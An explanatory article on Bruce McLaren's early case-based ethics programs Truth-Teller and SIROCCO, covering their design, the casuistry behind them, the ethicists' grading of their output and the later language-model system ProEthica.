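# Bruce McLaren's Case-Based Computer Models of Ethical Reasoning

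## Who Bruce McLaren is and why he began with cases

Bruce M. McLaren (born 1959) is an American computer scientist and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In the 1990s he wrote two of the earliest computer programs that reason about ethics. Truth-Teller, which he built with Kevin Ashley of the University of Pittsburgh, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO, which he developed in his doctoral research, takes a new problem in engineering ethics and finds the past rulings and provisions of professional codes that are relevant to it. Both programs use case-based reasoning rather than starting from a moral theory, which means they approach a new problem by finding similar past cases and comparing them with it.

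McLaren began with cases partly because he studied in a group that was already writing programs to argue from legal precedents, and partly because of the view that ethical principles are too abstract to deduce answers from.

### From factory scheduling to ethics

McLaren earned an undergraduate degree in computer science at Millersville University in Pennsylvania in 1981 and a master's at Pittsburgh in 1984. He began his career as a software engineer at General Electric. The University of Pittsburgh's alumni profile of him, *Built in Pittsburgh* (2026), also says that he worked for years on AI-based factory scheduling at Carnegie Mellon, then moved to Carnegie Group, a company spun off from the university. Carnegie Group built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to problems such as diagnosing faults in industrial machinery.

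In 1990, with a full-time job and a growing family, McLaren enrolled part-time in Pittsburgh's Intelligent Systems program. He finished a second master's degree in 1994 and a doctorate in 1999. His advisor, Ashley, worked in both that program and the university's law school. McLaren then led research and development at another company, OpenWebs, before he joined Carnegie Mellon as a systems scientist in 2002. He became an associate research professor in 2015 and a full professor in 2024. According to *Bruce M McLaren*, a profile by Digital Futures, the Stockholm research centre that hosted him in 2025, he spent more than twenty years in the commercial sector.

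Ethics is now a small part of his work. Since 2002 he has mostly researched educational technology, including tutoring software and Decimal Point, a game that teaches children decimals. One current project uses a language model to ask students Socratic questions after they solve a problem, so that they have to explain their reasoning.

### Why rules do not settle the answer

In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) called practical ethics a weak analytic domain. In such fields, including law, people must justify a decision with arguments or explanations because no deductive method or formal proof will yield the correct answer.

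A sign in a library reading room says "No food". A ham sandwich plainly breaks the rule, but a cough drop or a diabetic reader's glucose tablets may or may not. The rule is open-textured, meaning that its wording does not settle how it applies to concrete facts. Deduction can show that the tablets are forbidden if they are food, but it can't settle whether they are food, which is the point in dispute. The librarian could add a definition to the sign, then an exception for medical need, but would soon be arguing about whether a cough drop meets a medical need. In practice, people compare the tablets with clearer cases and see that they are more like an inhaler, which nobody minds, than like a sandwich.

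Professional codes raise the same difficulty with more at stake. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) described principles as abstract rules intended to guide judgment. He thought it difficult "if not impossible" to define them so that anyone could apply them deductively, because of the gap between open-textured principles and concrete facts. SIROCCO works around that gap by drawing on cases in which experts had already applied the principles.

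McLaren had another reason to doubt that a programmer could simply pick an ethical theory and encode it. In his 2011 book chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, he pointed out that philosophers disagree about which theory is best. The candidates include Aristotle's virtue ethics, Kant's ethics of respect for persons, the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill, and W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. McLaren thought each of these theories hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation.

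He also wrote there that first-order logic, the standard formal language of deduction, is "not applicable" to ethical reasoning. His argument does not support a claim that strong. Open texture prevents anyone from deriving a verdict from the principle alone, but it does not rule out formal methods altogether. By 2011 other researchers had developed formal models of argument in which a better counterargument can defeat a conclusion. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2005), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, report that case-based legal programs had influenced that work.

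### How HYPO argued from precedents

Anglo-American courts follow *stare decisis*, the standard that they should decide similar cases similarly. But the standard does not define similarity, and as Rissland and colleagues note, similarity can depend on one's viewpoint and on the outcome one wants. Opposing lawyers will point to different similarities between the same two cases, and both may be partly right. A program that reasons from precedents has to handle these competing views of similarity.

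In case-based reasoning, the reasoner describes a new problem, searches a store of past cases for similar ones, and applies something from them to the new problem, allowing for the differences. In planning or design, the reasoner takes a solution from a past case and adapts it. Legal reasoners instead borrow an interpretation, so if a court held that similar facts amounted to theft of a trade secret, the facts of the new case may too.

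Ashley developed HYPO for his own doctorate under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. It dealt with trade secrets and was the first legal program to reason from actual precedents. Its main device was the dimension, which described a recurring pattern of facts that gives a lawyer one way to approach a dispute, and recorded which side a change in those facts would help. One dimension concerned how often the plaintiff had disclosed the supposed secret. Other things being equal, more disclosures weakened the plaintiff's claim.

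Suppose a bakery sues a rival over a stolen recipe that the bakery had itself shown to four suppliers. HYPO would first analyse which dimensions applied to the facts. It would then retrieve past cases that shared some of those dimensions, sort them by how closely they were on point, and select the best ones for each side. From these it would generate an argument in three moves, illustrated here with invented precedents. The bakery might cite a case won by a plaintiff who had disclosed its secret to ten outsiders. The rival might respond that those ten had all signed confidentiality agreements, and cite another case in which a plaintiff with only two disclosures lost. The bakery might then reply that the losing plaintiff had published the secret in a trade magazine, which the bakery never did. Finally, HYPO would vary the facts, perhaps raising the number of suppliers to forty, to explore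 where each side's argument was strong or weak.

HYPO produced a set of arguments, and the user had to judge between them. Some later programs from the same line of research predicted which side would win.

When McLaren arrived, Ashley's students were adapting these ideas to other tasks. Vincent Aleven built CATO, which taught law students to argue with cases. In a controlled experiment, it taught the basic skills as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. CATO linked the facts of a case to the broader legal reasons they mattered, and Truth-Teller has a comparable hierarchy of reasons for telling the truth or keeping silent. The legal researchers had also found that they could use expert graders to test programs whose answers are not simply right or wrong, as McLaren and Ashley later did. Karl Branting had an expert grade analyses by his program GREBE and by law students, without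 telling the expert which were which, and GREBE compared favourably.

### Casuistry and Strong's five steps

Ethics has its own case-based tradition, called casuistry, which is moral reasoning that compares a problem with settled or paradigm cases instead of deducing an answer from a theory. For a long time the word was close to an insult. A British encyclopedia of 1900 reported the popular view of casuistry as "an attempt to achieve holy ends by unholy means". Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, arguing that the method was sound but had been misused.

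In *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, Ashley and Keefer (1996) describe the new casuistry as a reaction against approaches to ethics built on rules and principles. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had generally supported those approaches by describing moral development as stages that end with applying general principles. Carol Gilligan objected that many people look for practical solutions instead. Casuists hold that the hard part is describing and interpreting the dilemma correctly, and that the choice of action follows from that.

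Comparing cases can reveal that two moral judgments conflict, but it doesn't determine which one to give up. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) discusses an example from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapses at a family's door. The mother concludes that they must hand him over, because the Nazis will kill them all if they discover him. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. She can find no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and she changes her mind. But as Campbell admits, she could instead have resolved the conflict by accepting that the Oslo family should give up Marius. Paulo complains that most practitioners of case-based ethics are not very explicit about how they resolve such conflicts, or about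 how they get from cases to principles.

The medical ethicist Carson Strong had been more explicit than most. McLaren and Ashley took the following procedure from a chapter he published in 1988:

1. Identify the middle-level principles (narrower than a whole moral theory) and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation.
2. Identify the possible courses of action.
3. Identify the morally relevant factors, meaning the ways in which cases of this type can differ from one another. Comparison with other cases of the type helps to find them.
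4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or hypothetical, in which that option would be justifiable, and name the principle that justifies it there.
5. Compare the problem with the paradigm cases and determine which of them it is closest to, judging by the factors present.

One of the dilemmas that Ashley and Keefer gave students shows how this works. Dr. Lewis believes that an elderly patient with high blood pressure needs more than three days in hospital to recover from her demanding family. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, will pay for three at most. Should he report a more serious condition than she has? The relevant principles are honesty and a doctor's duty of care. He can tell the truth, lie, or look for another way to get her the rest. The factors include how badly she needs the hospital stay and whether help is available elsewhere. A paradigm case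 for lying might be a patient who has no other source of help and will die if the hospital sends her home. A paradigm case for honesty might be a healthy patient whose doctor wants to give her a holiday at public expense. Dr. Lewis's patient falls between them, probably closer to the healthy patient as long as he can still try a charity fund or a nursing home.

Strong's five steps include no rule for weighing one factor against another, so two careful people could complete them all and still disagree about which paradigm is closest. McLaren and Ashley worked on the fifth step. Their program, Truth-Teller, supplies the kind of comparison that step requires. They said that it does not implement Strong's whole procedure, and they intended to develop a fuller model later. Strong was among the five ethicists who graded the program's output.

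Ashley's own research only partly supports casuistry as an account of how people reason. Ashley and Keefer gave twelve dilemmas about disclosing information to fourteen high-school students and six graduate students of medical ethics. One graduate student resolved Dr. Lewis's problem by appealing to the principle that a false report would cheat everyone who pays for the system. Another started from the doctor's obligation to provide adequate care, listed alternatives he should investigate, and allowed the false report only if those failed. Ashley and Keefer identified this second approach, reasoning from the obligations of a role, as the strategy of the more experienced group. It depends on knowing the typical situations in which such obligations arise, but they conceded that it is not, strictly speaking, a case-based strategy. The sample was small, and they called their results preliminary.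 They also acknowledged that case-based reasoning is more controversial in ethics than in law.

McLaren next turned to engineering ethics, a field that had also adopted casuistry. Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, classes casuistry among the "bottom-up" techniques, which rely on moral intuitions rather than moral theories.

### A decade before the field took shape

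Machine ethics is the field that tries to enable computers to reason about ethics or act ethically. The name dates from 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in *AI Magazine*, but researchers did not organise around it until years later. McLaren and Ashley presented their first papers on the ethics project in 1994 and 1995, at meetings on case-based reasoning and cognitive science. McLaren completed his dissertation in 1999 and published the full account of SIROCCO in 2003.

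Researchers in machine ethics first met as a group in the autumn of 2005, at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McLaren came to the symposium with two finished programs and a paper on the lessons he had drawn from them. In their report on the meeting, *The status of machine ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) still called the field "newly emerging". McLaren (2006) wrote about the same two programs in a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that the Andersons edited, and their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, includes a chapter by him.

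The early date helps explain the first program's purpose. In 1995 McLaren and Ashley were interested in the difficulty people have combining abstract principles with specific cases and the reasons that lie between them, rather than in how to make a machine behave well. They wanted a program that could compare two cases to decide whether a reason or principle applies more strongly in one than in the other.

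## How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about honesty

Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about honesty and prints a few paragraphs comparing the reasons for and against telling the truth in each. Some reasons apply in both cases, some apply more strongly in one, and some apply in only one. The program does not recommend an action in either case. The user has to choose which two cases to compare because Truth-Teller, unlike the later SIROCCO, does not search for similar ones.

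### What a person has to enter

Someone first has to translate each dilemma by hand into a semantic network, a data structure made of labelled items and the links between them, because Truth-Teller cannot process written stories. The network lists the people involved, how they are related, what the main character could do, and the reasons for doing it.

McLaren and Ashley gave the people in each dilemma fixed roles. The truth teller has to make the decision, the truth receiver would hear the truth, and the network also lists anyone else the decision would affect. The relationships between them come from a taxonomy of about 80, including family ties, commercial dealings and acquaintance. The taxonomy also has more abstract categories for relationships of high trust, minimal trust and authority.

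In every dilemma, one possible action is to tell the truth and another is not to tell it, for example by lying or keeping silent. A few cases include a further option. For instance, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

Each reason supports one of the actions and has one or more beneficiaries. The reasons have their own taxonomy, based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, which groups them under four general reasons: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Each reason also has three attributes: how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. Selfish motives, such as staying silent to make money, also count as reasons because McLaren and Ashley wanted the program to distinguish selfish reasons from selfless ones.

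Their main example compares a lawyer with a coach. Victor is a young lawyer with his own business, and a client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. Should he admit that? Terry coaches a Little League team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months too old to play. Should he ignore it? The networks contain these reasons:

| | Victor | Terry |
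|---|---|---|
| Who would hear the truth | His client | The league authority |
| Reasons to tell the truth | Give the client the information a consumer needs; disclose his inexperience; protect the client from unknown future harm; earn goodwill that may benefit him later | Set an example of honesty for the children; uphold the rules for players on other teams |
| Reasons to keep silent | Make money; improve his professional standing | Keep a competitive advantage for himself and the team; spare Sammie distress |

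### The four phases

The program starts by matching up the two networks, a step called alignment. "Tell the truth" in Victor's case aligns with "tell the truth" in Terry's because they are the same action. No reason appears in both networks, so the program looks for a more general category that covers a reason from each. Victor's two reasons about disclosure and Terry's reason about the rules of the game both fall under fairness, which makes them an abstract match. Among the reasons for staying silent, Victor's money and professional standing match Terry's competitive advantage under the category of producing benefit. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

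In the qualification phase, the program first tags each reason without regard to the other case. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience receives high ratings for trust and duty because it concerns a professional adviser and a client. It counts as principled because the network links it to a principle that professionals should disclose their inexperience to people who depend on them, and as altruistic because the client benefits. Its criticality is average because the story mentions no critical consequences. Terry's reason to uphold the rules receives the same tags, except that trust and duty are average, because a coach's relationship with the players on other teams does not usually involve much of either.

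The program then compares reasons across the two cases. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if at least one of these conditions holds:

- X has higher criticality than Y.
- X rates higher than Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and lower on none of them.

Victor's and Terry's fairness reasons have the same criticality, and both are altruistic and principled. Victor's rates higher on trust and duty, so it is stronger. If Victor's reason had been selfish, neither would have been stronger, because the rule doesn't specify how to weigh trust against altruism.

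As printed, the rule can contradict itself. If one reason has more critical consequences, the other involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal, the rule makes each reason stronger than the other. McLaren and Ashley presumably meant criticality to take priority.

Truth-Teller also qualifies whole actions. Both of Terry's reasons for telling the truth are based on ethical principles. One is that people should take special care to be truthful when a child may learn from it, and the other is that players should follow the rules of a game. Victor's hope of earning goodwill has no such principle behind it, so the program tags telling the truth as fully principled only in Terry's case.

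Marshaling means selecting which similarities and differences to present. For Victor and Terry, the program first presents the reasons they share, then gathers any points that would help someone argue that one of them has the better case for telling the truth. It presents fairness as a similarity because the reason applies to both, and also as a difference because it is stronger for Victor.

The last phase, interpretation, turns the selected material into English that a reader without technical training can understand. The program moves through an augmented transition network, which works like a flow chart for building text, and each step produces roughly one sentence.

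### Two arguments and no verdict

Truth-Teller's finished text describes the two dilemmas as similar, lists the shared reasons, and then argues for each man in turn that he has the stronger basis for telling the truth. The only point it makes for Victor is that fairness matters more in his case because "it involves a higher level of trust and duty between Victor and Victor's client".

Four differences make the case for telling the truth stronger for Terry than for Victor. Terry can set an example of honesty for children. His reason for silence is weaker than Victor's, because the competitive advantage is probably small. His reasons for telling the truth are all principled and all altruistic, whereas Victor may be telling the truth partly to win future business.

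The program produces both arguments because each rests on a different comparison. The strength rule compares one reason with another, and no later step combines the results into an overall judgment. Truth-Teller also doesn't count the points. A four-to-one score would be a poor guide because the points about principle and altruism both depend on Victor's hope of earning goodwill. If the person coding the story had left out that hope, Victor's case for honesty would have looked better, even though he would have had one fewer reason to be honest.

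The text also leaves out two of the reasons in the networks. One is Victor's reason to protect someone from future harm by telling the truth, which Terry doesn't have and which seems at least as relevant a difference as Terry's example to children. The other is Sammie's distress, which only Terry has to consider. A reader deciding what either man should do would need to consider both.

### When the cases are hard to compare

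McLaren and Ashley also compared Victor with Josh. A man asks Josh where his neighbour Judy lives, and Josh recognises him from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three former wives, and Judy is the third.

This time the text starts with a difference between the dilemmas. They are "difficult to compare" because Josh's decision is a matter of life and death. The text gives Josh's two reasons for not telling the truth: the danger to Judy's life and her family's distress if the man killed her. Then it lists all six of Victor's reasons, including the possible future harm to his client, and describes them as far less critical. It does not argue which man has the better case for honesty.

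The change of approach comes from the marshaling phase, in which the program assigns each pair of cases to one of five comparison contexts:

1. Comparable dilemmas with similar reasons. The cases share reasons for telling the truth and also reasons for not telling it, whether the reasons are identical or match only at an abstract level.
2. Comparable dilemmas with similar criticality. What makes the cases alike is that both could have critical consequences.
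3. Comparable reasons. The cases share reasons for one of the two actions but not for the other.
4. Incomparable dilemmas with different reasons. The cases have no similar reasons for the same action.
5. Incomparable dilemmas with different criticality. The possible consequences are too unequal for a useful comparison.

Victor and Terry share reasons both for disclosure and for silence, so the program treats their dilemmas as comparable. A hypothetical surgeon who has never performed an operation, but has nothing to gain by hiding it, would share Victor's reason to disclose inexperience but none of Victor's reasons for silence. The program would then treat only some of the surgeon's and Victor's reasons as comparable.

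Each context has its own part of the flow chart, so the choice of context determines how the text opens and whether it includes an argument about the relative merits of telling the truth. This choice matters for casuistry because a paradigm case helps only if it resembles the problem in the right way. Josh's case would make a good paradigm for withholding the truth, but its justification doesn't apply to Victor, since nobody will die if he admits his inexperience.

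### How five ethicists graded the program

McLaren and Ashley tested the program while still developing it, mainly to find out what to improve. In 1994 a single professional ethicist scored its output for randomly selected pairs of cases. For a larger test, reported in 1995, they gave five graders 22 comparison texts. Truth-Teller had generated 20 of these, again from randomly selected pairs. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two.

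The graders knew that the set included both human and computer texts, but not how many of each or which were which. They scored every text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. For reasonableness, a 10 meant "very reasonable, sophisticated" and a 1 meant "totally unreasonable, wrong-headed". The other two scales worked in the same way. McLaren and Ashley asked the graders to treat the texts like short answers by college undergraduates, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it affected the substance.

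In a second experiment, the same ethicists graded five more of the program's texts, which compared Victor's case with five others, including Terry's and Josh's. They gave the five texts a single set of scores.

| Average score | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 program texts involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

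The human averages depend heavily on one very good text, which scored 9.0, 8.8 and 8.8. Going by those averages, the other human text must have scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than that on all three measures, which McLaren and Ashley found encouraging. But two human texts are far too few to show how well people do this task, and they concerned different pairs of cases from the program's texts. A pair with an obvious and interesting difference may be easier to write about. McLaren and Ashley acknowledged both problems and said a full comparison between people and the program would have been premature.

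The ethicists were not told where the texts came from, but after reading twenty in a row they could probably have guessed the origins of most of them. The program built all its texts from the same few patterns, and a phrase like "between Victor and Victor's client" does not sound like a law professor's writing. Guessing the origins might have led the ethicists to grade the texts more harshly or more generously.

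Two of the five graders had ties to the project or its researchers. Carson Strong's five-step procedure had helped inspire the project, and Matthew Keefer published a paper on ethical reasoning with Ashley the following year, when both worked at the University of Pittsburgh's Learning Research and Development Center. The other graders were Reidar Lie, James Nelson and Ross Parham. Strong and Keefer may still have graded strictly, but the scores are better evidence that Truth-Teller does a recognisable form of casuistry than that casuistry is a good way to reason about honesty.

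Context sensitivity was the program's lowest score in the first experiment and its highest in the second. McLaren and Ashley attributed the change partly to the graders understanding the program's task better. That is plausible, because someone who reads the Terry and Josh comparisons together can see the program change its approach, which is hard to notice in unrelated pairs. Still, each average in the second experiment comes from only five scores, one per grader, and the experiment included no human texts for comparison.

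McLaren and Ashley judged the program "somewhat successful". They concluded that its comparisons were mostly reasonable, but not as good as the ones people wrote. The results support a conclusion about that strong.

### What the graders found missing

Several graders complained that the program did no "what if" reasoning. It treats every fact in the network as fixed, whereas an ethicist considering Victor's case would ask whether he could bring in an experienced colleague, or whether the client had already guessed. McLaren and Ashley replied that such analysis would need a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people. They were considering varying the facts of a case, much as HYPO did.

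Ashley's later research suggests that this was a serious omission. Ashley and Keefer sorted students' answers to ethical dilemmas into three levels of sophistication. An answer could reach the highest level in two ways, neither of which Truth-Teller uses. The student could describe conditions under which a different action would be right and show that those conditions did not hold, or identify an action to reject and explain why.

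The graders also tended to question the abstract matches. One grader doubted that improving professional status and making money were usefully alike just because both produce a benefit. McLaren and Ashley suggested that the taxonomy might need a more specific category for these reasons, such as selfish benefits from a job. Alternatively, they suggested that people might usually look for exact matches when they think about ethical dilemmas, in which case the program would need a way to determine when an abstract match is worth mentioning.

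The complaint also bears on whether the program can compare the two dilemmas at all. Victor and Terry have no identical reasons, so the program treats their dilemmas as comparable only because it matches disclosure with the rules of a game under the heading of fairness, and money and status with a sporting advantage under the heading of producing benefit. Without those two matches, it would have put the pair in the fourth context, for dilemmas with no similar reasons, and would have had no basis for arguing that either man had the better case for telling the truth.

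## How SIROCCO finds relevant rulings and code provisions

SIROCCO searches a store of decided cases for the rulings and code provisions that bear on a new problem, a task Truth-Teller leaves to its user. The name stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes. McLaren meant it to help engineers and students, who would then analyse the problem themselves. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that SIROCCO, like Truth-Teller, avoids moral judgments.

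### Defining a principle by its applications

The librarian with the "No food" sign could stop trying to define food and keep a notebook of rulings: sandwich refused, glucose tablets allowed, cough drop allowed, flask of soup refused. A definition that states conditions, such as "anything people eat for nourishment", is intensional. The notebook is an extensional definition because it lists instances. After a few years, it would probably be a better guide for new staff than any wording on the sign.

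The entries would help the staff more if each one recorded which facts had mattered. "Glucose tablets allowed" is little help when a reader brings in orange juice. If the entry adds "because the reader is diabetic and they leave no mess", the staff can see that the first reason may apply to the juice but the second may not. McLaren called this linking of an abstract principle to specific facts "operationalization", and observed that experts often do it when they explain their decisions.

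McLaren hypothesized that a store of such links, together with the past cases that experts cite, would help a program predict which principles and cases are relevant to a new problem. Strictly, an extensional definition lists everything a term covers, but no record of rulings is ever complete. Someone still has to judge, for example, whether orange juice is enough like glucose tablets. SIROCCO therefore needs a way to measure similarity as well as a store of past applications.

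### The Board of Ethical Review

The engineers' equivalent of the notebook is the work of the Board of Ethical Review, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created in 1954 to give expert opinions on how its code applies to specific cases. According to NSPE, the Board has seven licensed members, appointed by the society's president, and has produced more than 650 opinions since 1958. NSPE's *Easy Access to Everything Ethics* (2020) describes a database of these opinions that engineers can search by year, keyword, code section or any of 42 subject areas. A typical opinion sets out the facts, poses one or more questions, discusses them in light of the code and sometimes earlier opinions, and gives a conclusion.

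McLaren studied hundreds of these opinions. One of his examples, Case 90-5, concerns an apartment building whose tenants had sued the owner to make him repair various defects. The owner's attorney hired Engineer A to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A found serious structural defects that the lawsuit did not mention, and he believed they put the tenants in immediate danger. The attorney told him to keep this confidential because it was part of the lawsuit, and he complied. The Board concluded that he had acted unethically by not telling the tenants and the public authorities.

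McLaren identified several techniques the Board uses to apply the code to the facts. The most basic is to name the facts that make a provision apply. For example, the provision that makes public safety paramount applies to Engineer A because he knew of a danger to the building's residents.

The Board also resolves conflicts between provisions. The code required Engineer A to act as a faithful agent of his client and keep the client's information confidential, but the Board decided that the tenants' safety came first. That decision depends on the facts, so it does not establish that safety overrides confidentiality when the risk is slight or remote.

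Sometimes the Board considers hypothetical facts instead. It might add that an engineer who had found only peeling paint would have had no reason to break a confidence. Such a remark shows where a principle stops applying, which the actual case may not show.

### From a story to a list of suggestions

SIROCCO cannot read the opinions. A person has to transcribe each case into a restricted language, which *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes as "limited but expressive". The transcription takes the form of a chronology, a list of facts in the order in which they happened. In simplified English, Case 90-5 might look like this:

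1. The tenants sue the owner over defects in the building.
2. The owner's attorney hires Engineer A.
3. Engineer A inspects the building.
4. Engineer A discovers structural defects that endanger the tenants.
5. Engineer A reports the defects to the attorney.
6. The attorney tells Engineer A to keep them confidential.
7. Engineer A does not inform the tenants or the authorities.

The seventh fact is the conduct in question. The order of the facts can change the moral problem. If Engineer A had warned the tenants before the attorney asked him to keep quiet, the list would contain nearly the same facts, but nobody could accuse him of concealing a danger.

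The program then retrieves cases in two stages. Two other Board opinions about inspections, chosen here for illustration, show why it needs both. In Case 82-2, a couple considering buying a house hired an engineer to inspect it, and he sent a copy of his report to the sellers' estate agents. The Board found that he should not have. In Case 89-7, an owner selling an apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure and told him in confidence about electrical and mechanical faults. The engineer realised that these could injure the occupants but did not report them to any public authority. The Board found that he should have.

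The first stage compares cases by the kinds of fact they contain, without working out how those facts fit together. Both opinions resemble Case 90-5 by this measure, since each has an engineer, a client, an inspection and a question about confidential information. The comparison is crude but quick enough to run on every stored case, and it produces a short list of candidates.

The second stage uses structural mapping, which pairs the facts and people of one case with their counterparts in another. Case 89-7 maps well to Case 90-5 because its occupants correspond to the tenants, its client to the owner's side of the lawsuit, and its engineer's silence to Engineer A's silence. The most important facts of Case 90-5 have no counterparts in Case 82-2, because the house there was in good condition and the engineer disclosed information.

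Finding the best mapping takes some computation. Two cases with seven facts each allow 5,040 ways of pairing all the facts one to one, and more if some facts can go unpaired. SIROCCO uses A* search, a standard method that builds a solution step by step and avoids trying every possibility. For each partial mapping *n*, A* calculates

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the value of the pairs made so far and *h* is an estimate of how much the remaining facts could add. The search always extends the partial mapping with the highest *f*. If *h* never underestimates what is still possible, the first complete mapping that comes out on top is the best one.

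The operationalizations then connect the mapping to the code. In Case 89-7 the Board tied the duty to protect the public to the facts that the engineer knew of faults that could injure the occupants and did not report them. Because those facts have counterparts in Case 90-5, the same provision is a good candidate there. The user would get lists of possibly relevant past cases and provisions. The provisions would cover public safety and probably also loyalty to the client and confidentiality. The list of cases might not include Case 82-2, although someone writing an argument could want it as an example of a case where confidentiality took priority.

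### Testing against the Board's own citations

McLaren tested SIROCCO on problems that the Board had already decided, comparing the program's suggestions with the provisions and cases that the Board had cited. Recall is the share of the Board's citations that the program suggests, and precision is the share of the program's suggestions that the Board cited. If the Board cited four provisions and the program suggests six, including three of the four, its recall is 75% and its precision is 50%.

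In one experiment, an ablation, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that did not use operationalization information, to measure how much that information contributed. The full program predicted the relevant principles and cases more accurately, which is the most direct evidence for his hypothesis. Both versions worked from the same transcribed cases, so the difference came from the Board's links between provisions and facts.

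McLaren also found that SIROCCO did better than a full-text retrieval program, which searches the words of the opinions. Full-text search needs no transcription, so if it had worked equally well, there would have been little reason to transcribe cases for SIROCCO. The comparison does not show which feature of SIROCCO was responsible, because the text program lacked both the structured chronologies and the Board's links and citations.

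Both results are relative. They show that the Board's explanations help to predict what it will cite next, but not how far an engineer could rely on any particular list of suggestions.

The Board's citations are also an imperfect standard of relevance. The Board could not have cited opinions it issued after the test case, so a program that suggested a helpful later opinion would lose marks. The Board may also have overlooked an older case or left out a provision it thought too obvious to mention.

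A program that agreed perfectly with the Board could still be morally wrong. NSPE's code once forbade engineers to compete on price. The society defended the ban as protecting public safety, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that it broke antitrust law. A program that predicted the Board's citations perfectly in the 1960s would have directed engineers to that provision, whether or not it was justified. Extensional definitions preserve the mistakes of the people who made them, and a long line of precedents can make a mistake look better supported than it is.

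NSPE quotes Michael Davis, a philosopher who works on engineering ethics, as arguing that the Board's opinions prove the subject is "in some sense, objective". He also thinks they give engineers a model of how to discuss their obligations. Consistent opinions over several decades are decent evidence that engineers share standards and can apply them, but weaker evidence that the standards are right, because the Board's members all belong to one society and can read their predecessors' decisions.

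### When the program should keep quiet

A search for the most similar case always finds one, however remote. If an engineer described a dilemma unlike any the Board had considered, some opinion would still rank first, and a user could easily mistake it for a relevant precedent.

In *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows* (2001), McLaren and Ashley concluded from experiments with SIROCCO, a case-based reasoning (CBR) program, that it would sometimes be better for the program to report that it lacked the knowledge to make suggestions. They added three metarules for deciding whether to offer advice, which draw on progressively deeper knowledge of the program's matching algorithm. A shallow check might look only at the best case's score, and a deeper one at whether the matching facts were those the Board had tied to a provision.

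The metarules improved the program's overall performance in experiments. How useful that is to a user depends on how much it matters when the program suggests nothing. A student who gets no suggestions loses a few minutes, but an engineer worried about a building might prefer a weak suggestion to none, provided the program labelled it as weak.

### The cost of encoding cases

The main practical objection to SIROCCO is that people have to encode every case by hand, both the stored cases and each new problem. To encode a new problem, they must list the people involved, put the events in order and pick out the conduct in question, which is already a good part of the analysis.

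Hand encoding also affects what the program finds. Two people may transcribe the same story differently, and a match can fail because of their wording. McLaren's project tried to reduce this problem with a web tool that helped people enter cases consistently. Even with the tool, anyone who has read the Board's discussion knows which facts the Board thought important and may record those more carefully, while an engineer with an undecided problem has no such guide.

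Language models can now do much of the transcription. Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber at Drexel University in Philadelphia developed ProEthica, which applies these models to the same Board's opinions. In *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, Rauch (2025) described an early design and reported encouraging tests without giving figures. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) demonstrated a working version on Case 24-2, about an engineer's use of AI.

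ProEthica represents a case with nine kinds of component. Roles, such as engineer or client, generate abstract principles, and these in turn specify concrete obligations. States and resources describe the situation and the knowledge available in it. Events prompt actions, while capabilities and constraints limit what the professional can or may do. An ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each kind of component, restricts what the language model can produce. The model goes through the text three times, and a person reviews the results of each pass:

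| Pass | Extracted from Case 24-2 | Example | User's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 4 roles, 16 states, 29 resources | The engineer lacks competence in AI | Edited 2 definitions, approved 1 new class |
| Norms | 18 principles, 18 obligations, 18 constraints, 20 capabilities | Verify AI-generated designs | Modified 3 definitions, approved 2 new classes |
| Time | 3 events, 7 actions, with 12 temporal relations and 6 causal chains | The engineer uses AI without verification | Adjusted 1 causal chain |

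The user made six corrections to well over a hundred items, which is far less work than writing a chronology from scratch. Errors may remain, though, because checking such a long list against an opinion is tedious, and a user who skims it will also correct very little. The language model listed exactly eighteen principles, eighteen obligations and eighteen constraints for one opinion, which may reflect how it fills in lists more than what the case contains.

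After extraction, ProEthica analyses the case. In Case 24-2 it identified a tension between efficiency and competence, and a conflict between delivering on time and validating the design. It also listed five alternatives the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. The graders of Truth-Teller had noted that its output lacked such alternatives. Finally, ProEthica generates an interactive timeline of the case, with links to the code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

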